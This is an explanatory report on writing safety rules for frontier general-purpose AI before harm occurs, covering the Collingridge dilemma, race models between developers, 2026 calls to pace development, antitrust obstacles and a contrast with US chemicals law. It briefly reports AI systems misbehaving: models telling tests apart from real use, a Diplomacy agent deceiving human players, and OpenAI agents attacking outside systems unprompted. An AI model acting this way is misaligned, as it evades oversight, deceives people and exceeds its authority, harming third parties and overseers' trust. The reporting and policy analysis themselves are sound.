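# Setting safety standards for general-purpose AI before harm occurs

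## Why rules are hard to write before harm occurs

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) set out what a developer must test, what it must guard against and when it must hold a model back. In many older industries, such rules followed accidents, which showed lawmakers what to require. Since about 2023, governments and companies have been trying to write rules for the most capable AI models before harm occurs. Scholars of technology described some of the difficulties decades before these models existed, while others result from how the models work.

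### The models and their makers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their own products. One model may draft contracts for a law firm, write software for a bank and answer patients' questions through a hospital's app. The definition accompanying Recital 100 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, similarly describes a model that "displays significant generality" and that other companies can integrate into their own systems.

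A list of uses could not settle which AI models are general-purpose, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, used a measure of size instead. Under its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the law presumes that a model is among the most advanced and may cause harm on a large scale, and extra duties apply.

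A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In late 2026 the clearest examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with several Chinese companies not far behind. The group is small because entry is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

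AI companies replace their models within months. That survey, published in February 2026, listed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among current language systems. By December, all three companies had released a newer generation. Over roughly the year before the survey, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) also went from reliably finishing some programming jobs that take a person under ten minutes to reliably finishing some that take about half an hour. They have since improved well beyond that. If a legislature takes two years to pass a bill, the law will apply to newer models than the ones its drafters had in mind.

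### Too little knowledge, then too little control

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because the technology is entrenched, meaning that customers, suppliers and investors have arranged their affairs around it and will resist a change. Collingridge thought some technologies become more entrenched than others, and his warning signs included long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI shows at least the last two, with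 hundreds of billions of dollars announced for data centres.

Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's remedy. He asked for decisions that are cheap to undo, rather than better forecasts, and called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He also wanted society to keep several technical options available and to favour technologies whose errors can be detected quickly. He said less about who should take part in such decisions, or how people without power would be heard.

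Since 1980, controlling new technologies has been less difficult than the bleakest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviewed that experience and found that the difficulty is real but varies between technologies. A new technology can pose a familiar risk, as when a new engine emits pollutants whose effects regulators already understand. Control proved hardest when a technology caused harm in a previously unknown way, when the risk depended mostly on how people chose to use the technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined. The article put AI in the last of these groups.

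The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge's is about knowledge. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as what happens when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) uses privacy law to explain how this happens. Drafters of privacy law describe the technology as it exists when they write, the technology changes, and the law's wording no longer matches the practices that worried them.

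Lawmaking can be too slow to keep up with technology (the pacing problem), and lawmakers may not know what to require. These problems need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve the pacing problem but would still not know what to put in the law. AI presents both problems at once. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" because AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess.

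Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, added reasons why AI in particular would escape ordinary regulation. Its uses cut across industries and the jurisdictions of government agencies, and governments fear losing ground to other countries. He expected no comprehensive regulation "for some time", unless a disaster provoked a drastic and ill-suited response. He was too pessimistic about Europe, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 without a disaster having forced them through.

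Anticipatory governance means making rules and institutions for a technology before its main harms are known. David Guston, who developed the idea around nanotechnology, defined it more broadly in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its parts are foresight, public engagement, and integration, by which he meant natural and social scientists working together and learning from each other. In his slides *Anticipatory Governance* (2012), Guston insisted that anticipating is not predicting. He traced the word to the Latin for taking something beforehand and noted that it is related to "capable". A town can train a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn. Critics objected that nanotechnology was too indistinct to govern in this way, and that objection probably applies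 more strongly to general-purpose AI.

### What generality adds

Regulators usually start with what a product is for. A drug treats a particular condition and a lift has a maximum load, so a tester can check whether each is safe for its purpose. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose. Its developer sells access to thousands of other businesses, and Bengio and colleagues observe that neither the developer nor a regulator can easily follow everything those businesses do with it, which makes thorough testing before release very hard. Regulating the model's uses instead creates other problems. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that uses are scattered and difficult to police, and that policing them may intrude on people's liberties. Rules for a loosely defined technology can also fail to cover what they were meant to restrict. When legislators tried to ban cloning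 and stem-cell research, they defined the banned research clumsily, and ordinary scientific progress led researchers to work the bans didn't cover.

Developers do not decide in advance everything a model will be able to do. They train it on a very large body of data and then test it to find out. The legal scholar Noam Kolt collects cases in which the results surprised them. With longer training alone, one model went from complete failure on a set of logic and mathematics questions to near-perfect accuracy. An agent that researchers trained to play Diplomacy, a strategy game built on negotiation, learned to deceive its human opponents. Testers find only the abilities they look for, so a model may have others that nobody has noticed. Passing a test has also become weaker evidence of safety, since Bengio and colleagues report that it is now more common for models to distinguish a test from real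 use. A rule that lists dangerous abilities may therefore omit an important one, and requiring tests may make people too confident that a model is safe.

Rule-writers also lack accident rates for severe harm from AI comparable to the crashes per flight that aviation regulators and insurers can use. A short period without a severe accident is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose severe accidents happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops below 5 per cent only when λ is greater than about 3/T. If a model has been in use for six months (T = 0.5) without a severe accident, that record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about six a year.

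Combining the records of successive models would make T longer. But the total is informative only if the new model behaves like the old ones, and its new abilities are the reason for concern. Smaller harms such as fraud do leave evidence, though Bengio and colleagues find little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

### Four instruments

A voluntary code is a set of promises that companies choose to sign, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking them. The companies usually write it themselves or through an industry group, though a government may draft the text and invite them to sign. Signatories mostly check their own compliance, if anyone checks at all. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, published by Carnegie Council, describes a review of AI "soft law", the broader category of non-binding instruments that includes these codes. About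 two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. A company that breaks a code risks its reputation. Marchant notes that insurers and business partners can also make compliance a condition of dealing with the company, and that government agencies can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. He stresses, however, that only the "good guys" comply.

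A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how something must be built, tested or managed. Committees of experts write it within a standards body, which may be run by industry, work under a public mandate, or both. The engineers' society IEEE, for example, launched an initiative on AI ethics in 2016 and had approved work on fourteen standards by the time Marchant wrote, including one on fail-safe design for autonomous systems. A company can check its own conformity or pay a certification body to do so. A company that falls short may lose its certificate and any customers who insist on one, but it faces no fine unless a law or contract makes the standard binding.

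A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them, usually under a government regulator. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It writes rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, must generally approve, and its examiners inspect the firms. It can fine or suspend brokers who break the rules, or expel them from the business. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to be members. If membership were optional, a similar body for AI would be closer to a voluntary code, though it would have its own staff.

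A legislature that passes a statute often leaves an agency to fill in the detail. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, and must give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand the models' limits. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines. A voluntary Code of Practice supports the Act by giving developers one way to show that they comply, though they may instead persuade the Commission that another method is adequate.

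### Waiting and acting early

The strongest argument for waiting is that rules last a long time. Adam Thierer (2022), an American policy analyst, writes of the "near-permanence of regulation" and prefers instruments that are easier to change. If a legislature guesses wrong about a young technology, the rule may stay in force after evidence has shown the mistake. The AI Act's threshold already shows this problem. It is based on the computing power used in training, yet Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from extra computing power used while a model is answering. Even if the threshold tracked ability well when lawmakers chose it, it may do so less well each year. The drafters foresaw some of this, since the Commission must adjust the threshold when the technology requires it and can designate a model that falls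 below it.

Early rules can also lock in a poor method. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s came to determine a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When few people understand a hazard, one expert's error can become the standard. Much of the expertise in AI is held by frontier developers, which gives them a clear opportunity to shape requirements around what they already do. Even neutral requirements may protect them from competition, because a compliance department that costs the same at every company is a small expense for one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model but a serious obstacle for a newcomer.

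However, some harm may be impossible to reverse. Learning from accidents works when society can absorb the accident and repair the damage. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if nature does not suddenly collapse or change permanently in the meantime. Some AI releases already fail a similar condition, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy) cannot recall them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that even rules on release may come too late, because a dangerous model already exists inside the company and someone may steal it. Competition between developers adds to the pressure to release early. Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis should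 therefore give more weight to the worst outcomes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already called for safety standards on similar grounds.

The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it does not settle which rule to adopt, and a bad rule can be hard to reverse too. Much of the disagreement is about which mistake would be harder to undo. Collingridge's test applies to rules as well as to machines. It favours early requirements that are easy to revise and that produce knowledge, such as tests before release, incident reports and protection for employees who speak up. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, according to Bengio and colleagues. These requirements answer much of the case for waiting, since a reporting form is easier to rewrite than a ban, but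 they do not by themselves stop a release. If a test finds a dangerous ability, someone must still have the authority to hold the model back and a reason to use that authority while competitors go ahead.

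## Why competing developers hold back

When a frontier developer delays a model to make it safer, it alone risks losing customers, staff and investors to rivals, while everyone, including those rivals, benefits from the lower risk. A developer can therefore believe that the whole industry is moving too fast and still conclude that it should not slow down. Whether refusing to slow down is in its own interest depends on how much it would lose in a disaster and what it expects its competitors to do.

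### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a disaster is 5 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if only one is fast and 25 per cent if both are fast. In a disaster, each developer loses L, whoever caused it. A developer's expected payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of disaster times L.

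With L = 50, one developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 47.5 | 20 − 0.20 × 50 = 10 |
| Developer is fast | 80 − 0.20 × 50 = 70 | 50 − 0.25 × 50 = 37.5 |

A developer does better by being fast whatever its rival does. It expects 70 rather than 47.5 if the rival is careful, and 37.5 rather than 10 if the rival is fast. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both are fast and each expects 37.5, although each would have expected 47.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful does not solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

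A larger L changes the result. Against a careful rival, moving fast gains an extra 30 of the market and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so care is the better choice when 0.15 × L exceeds 30, that is, when L exceeds 200. Against a fast rival, moving fast gains the same 30 but adds only 5 points, because the danger is already high. L must then exceed 600 for care to be the better choice, and above that level care is better against either rival.

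When L is between 200 and 600, each developer is careful only if it expects the other to be. At L = 300, two careful developers expect 35 each and two fast ones expect −25 each. But a developer that is sure its rival will be fast expects −25 if it is fast too and −40 if it is careful. If it puts a probability q on the rival being careful, being careful is the better choice when q is greater than 300/L − 0.5, which is 50 per cent at L = 300 and 25 per cent at L = 400. In this range, an inspector who can show each developer what the other is doing may be enough to make both careful.

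Inspection alone does not help at L = 50, because a developer that knows its rival is careful still prefers to be fast. Being fast gains a developer 22.5 against a careful rival and 27.5 against a fast one, so an expected penalty above 27.5 makes being careful the better choice in both cases. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches only half of the violations, the fine must exceed 55, which is more than half the value of the whole market.

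L does not include harm to outsiders. Suppose a disaster would also cost the public 2,000. If both developers switch from careful to fast, the public's expected loss rises by 0.20 × 2,000 = 400, which is four times the value of the market. Neither developer counts any of this loss. Courts could make developers pay for some of the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it has, so liability may never raise L enough. The public may also gain from having better models sooner, and the developers do not count all of that gain either.

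Before any harm has occurred, the developers can disagree about every number. With L = 300 again, suppose one developer thinks that going fast alone raises the chance of disaster to only 10 per cent. It expects 80 − 30 = 50 from going fast and 35 from taking care, so it goes fast. Its rival may accept the higher risk figures and still go fast in response, because −25 is better than −40. One optimistic developer is therefore enough for both to go fast, and there is no accident record that could change its mind.

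### Formal models of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), before there were frontier developers in today's sense. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

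Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams n and the enmity e between them. It falls as μ grows, because the outcome then depends more on capability and a team gains less by lowering its safety.

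Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Putting e = 1 and μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is and gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead. If the two are nearly level, it takes almost no precautions. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only when it is weak. Public information can still be safer than private information when enmity is low and μ is small. When teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams lowers the risk because a weak team is then less likely to win.

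Frontier developers in 2026 can compare one another's models on public benchmarks, so they are closest to the right-hand column. The result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not openness in general. A developer can publish its precautions without revealing how close it is to its next model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked what would make developers cooperate instead. They treated the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). They named five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each has a counterpart in the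 worked example. A developer is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful (a higher q), if it gains more when both are careful (the 47.5), and if it loses less by being careful alone (the 10). It also helps if it gains less by going fast alone (the 70) and if a race between the two would hurt it more (the 37.5). Their proposals included joint safety research and more outside oversight.

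The 2013 results rest on assumptions that only partly fit today's industry. The model describes a single race in which one team wins everything. Real developers share a market and compete again at every release, so a developer can take precautions as long as its rival does and stop if the rival cheats. In the model, every precaution also slows a team down, but some real precautions improve the product, such as those that keep an agent from deleting a customer's files. The model also has no courts, regulators or inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged how much they had simplified, and suggested giving teams different levels of enmity and letting the race unfold over time.

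Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can sometimes have the same effect.

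In the worked example, this would mean that a careful developer keeps more of the market when its rival is fast. At L = 50, a good reputation would have to cut the fast developer's share from 80 to below 52.5 for care to be the better choice in every case. Reputation would have to cancel almost all of the advantage of speed. This is easier with a visible practice that takes little effort, such as publishing test results, than with a delay of several months. Amodei also concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

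### Calls to slow down in 2026

If the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry well, developers will say they want everyone to slow down but won't slow down alone. That is roughly what happened in 2023, after an open letter asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed it and no developer paused. Competition is the obvious explanation, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

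In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A developer with L between 200 and 600 would make this offer and mean it, but a developer with L = 50 could also make it if it expected others to refuse.

Employees made the next call on 28 July, when more than 1,200 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive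 pressure", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the letter's wording.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement straight away. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two, spent on making models reliably do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

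1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

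Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and rival chief executives quickly supported its chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records that Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but left the details open. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Musk also wanted competitors to test one another's models before release, including those of three or four leading Chinese companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing an industry body to test models.

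This support is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even at L = 50, both developers prefer shared care to a shared race, so each would sincerely welcome a slowdown that bound the other. What a developer does alone is more informative, and the record there is mixed. Embedded evaluators take away some of a company's privacy but hardly slow it down. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to fix what they find. Some developers had meanwhile weakened their earlier safety commitments. But Altman said that OpenAI had paused its model training after its agents' attacks, though no law required it to. A company may take a danger more seriously once it has experienced a small version of it.

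### Disputes about the danger and the motives

The loudest objections came from people who rejected the estimates of risk. President Donald Trump called the warnings "hoaxes". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science" and that making them was "irresponsible". In the same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. For someone who puts the chance near zero, moving fast is worthwhile at almost any L. Huang has a financial interest in a faster race because Nvidia sells the chips it requires, but that does not make him wrong.

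Others questioned the motives of those asking for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers down. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked for a slower pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view, everyone accepts that AI needs rules, and the dispute is about who writes them.

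The critics have identified a problem that the worked example does not show, because its two developers start with equal market shares. If one of them already held 70% of the market, a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the 70/30 split, and the smaller developer would give up its best chance of catching up. The smaller developer may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and the leader may propose the slowdown for such reasons too. But a rule that benefits the leader can also make a disaster less likely. Judging a particular proposal requires knowing whether its burdens fall mainly on the largest developers and whether smaller ones have a say in the details.

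### Investment and China

Frontier developers have also committed large sums in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements worth up to $517 billion for computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend years into the future. They conclude that investors have put their money behind rapid development and will not let the companies slow down.

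That conclusion needs an extra step, because a bill that a developer owes whatever it does lowers every figure in the table equally and leaves the better choice unchanged. The bill matters only if a bad year would leave the developer unable to pay. Suppose each developer owes 30. A careful developer with a fast rival takes in only 20 and cannot cover the bill even if no disaster occurs, whereas a developer that keeps pace takes in at least 50. Heavy commitments therefore make it more dangerous to be the only careful company. They would be less of an obstacle to a slowdown that applied to everyone, if total sales held up. Politicians also have to consider the wider economy, since Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent.

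The same dilemma arises between countries. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may lose its lead and the world may be no safer. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone worse off. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, and published weights cannot be recalled. Amodei rules out a general pause because of these concerns. He insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American controls on chip exports while talks with China continue.

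This argument gives a clearer reason to limit the length of a slowdown than to reject one altogether. A country with a lead of several months can use some of that time for safety work and stay ahead, and export controls may lengthen the lead. How much time it can safely use depends on how fast its rival is moving and whether that rival would slow down too. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that rivals have checked each other before, citing a 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their missile sites. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because training runs are harder to find and count than missile sites. The White House has already taken a smaller step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

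### Antitrust limits on an agreement

Developers within one country could sign a contract with inspections and penalties, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing a justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, fears that a court would treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

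A court that did weigh benefits against harms might still refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market.

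The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who then stop work on similar models until the problem is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect that anyone will stop. The risk is greatest if the companies sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with a shared auditor. Felstead observes that the features that would make developers keep to a pause, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, would also help to prove an unlawful agreement. The developers in the worked example therefore cannot safely write the penalty of 27.5 into a contract with each other.

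Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and they ask for three times their losses and a court order ending the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they built the case from public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. A court may well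 find that general statements of support do not amount to an agreement, but the threat of years of litigation gives company lawyers a reason to advise silence in the meantime.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that this was his personal opinion. Felstead does not want a general exemption either. He favours a narrow mechanism for safety, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary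 collusion.

Much of the useful work may not need an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes that existing law leaves more room for joint safety efforts than one would expect from the debate over an exemption. This is compatible with Felstead's warning, which is about joint pauses in particular. Competitors might reduce output by agreeing on a release date, but not by developing a shared test for dangerous abilities. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and clearer guidance could distinguish the two kinds of conduct.

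### From private agreement to legislation

Legislation would avoid the antitrust problem almost entirely, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can build its own successors, and a power to control the pace of frontier development more generally. One suggested limit was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

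If every developer has to wait, none of them can take 80 of the market by skipping the wait, so even a developer whose L is small has less reason to hurry. To be deterred from breaking the rule, developers would still have to expect a penalty larger than their gain, so the law would need inspectors who can detect violations. The law would also not bind developers outside American jurisdiction. Anthropic says it has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily, which gives others a chance to see what the rules would cost.

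The first reactions were poor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Republicans in Congress have done little to regulate AI, but Democrats, whose leaders have called for a bill, will control both chambers from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to meet resistance from the White House. They would also have to choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the gains from speed, and the president and the companies they want to regulate still disagree about how great the danger is.

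## Chemicals: damage first, then law

The United States Congress argued for five years about how dangerous industrial chemicals were and what it would cost to control them. By the time it passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, some of the harm was already public. Factory workers had uncontrollable tremors, Virginia had closed a river to fishing, and fish across the country contained fluid from electrical transformers. Chemicals are an obvious contrast with AI because the law came after the harm, although that pattern describes how chemicals law began better than how it works now.

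### The cases behind the 1976 Act

Before 1976, American law covered drugs, food additives and pesticides, and limited air and water pollution. Most other chemicals, including solvents, dyes and the ingredients of plastics, went on sale without review. In *Toxic Substances* (2016), Auer, Kover and colleagues, former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recall that nobody had a list of the chemicals that American companies made. Manufacturers had used PCBs, a family of long-lasting oily compounds, in electrical transformers for more than 40 years, and by the 1970s scientists were finding them in fish around the country.

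Allied Chemical patented the pesticide Kepone in 1952. Laboratory tests as early as the 1950s indicated that it disrupted hormones and probably caused cancer, according to the Library of Virginia (2025). In 1974 two former Allied executives began making it under contract in a converted petrol station in Hopewell, Virginia, with 30 to 35 workers. White dust filled the building, and the workers, who wore no protective equipment, developed what they called the "Kepone shakes". Much of the liquid waste ended up in the James River.

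State regulators found out about the plant late and mostly by luck. The air pollution board heard of it after a leak of a different chemical, and its inspector read a description of the process that omitted the product's toxicity. The water board learned of the waste from a chance conversation. The plant closed in July 1975 because one worker, on his wife's advice, went to a doctor, who sent a blood sample to the federal Centers for Disease Control. State health officials then found Kepone poisoning in 76 of 149 workers. In December the governor banned fishing in the river, and parts of the ban lasted until 1988. A judge fined Allied $13.24 million, the largest pollution penalty up to that time.

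The Collingridge dilemma assumes that a technology's harms are not yet known. In Hopewell, some knowledge of the harms existed, but it was in the manufacturer's files.

A White House advisory council, rather than these cases, gave Congress the idea for the law. The council recommended it in 1971 because existing controls dealt with most pollutants only after the damage was obvious, and it wanted the government to give up its "purely reactive posture". *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, an article published the following year in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, follows the bill through three Congresses. The Senate wanted companies to submit test results for nearly every new chemical 90 days before producing it, while the House wanted this only for chemicals that EPA had already listed as likely to be dangerous. Dow Chemical listed 27 existing statutes to argue that no new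 law was necessary, and Senator John Tunney said he had "never seen such an effective lobbying effort".

While the two chambers disagreed, more evidence came in. In EPA's *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act* (1975), the agency's deputy head used vinyl chloride, a plastics ingredient linked to a rare liver cancer, to argue for testing chemicals before they spread. The pesticide Kepone was in the news throughout 1976. An EPA page, *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Enforcement*, names it first among the chemicals that had worried the public, although the Act excludes pesticides and would not have covered it. Both chambers also voted to single out PCBs for a ban. The election mattered too, because manufacturers expected a Democratic president who might sign something stricter, and President Gerald Ford did not want to veto a popular bill weeks before the vote.

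### Old chemicals and new ones

The Act treated about 62,000 chemicals already on the market differently from later ones. Companies could go on selling the old ones without testing them. To require tests, EPA had to issue a rule, which meant showing that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. Where exposure was modest, EPA therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require companies to test for it.

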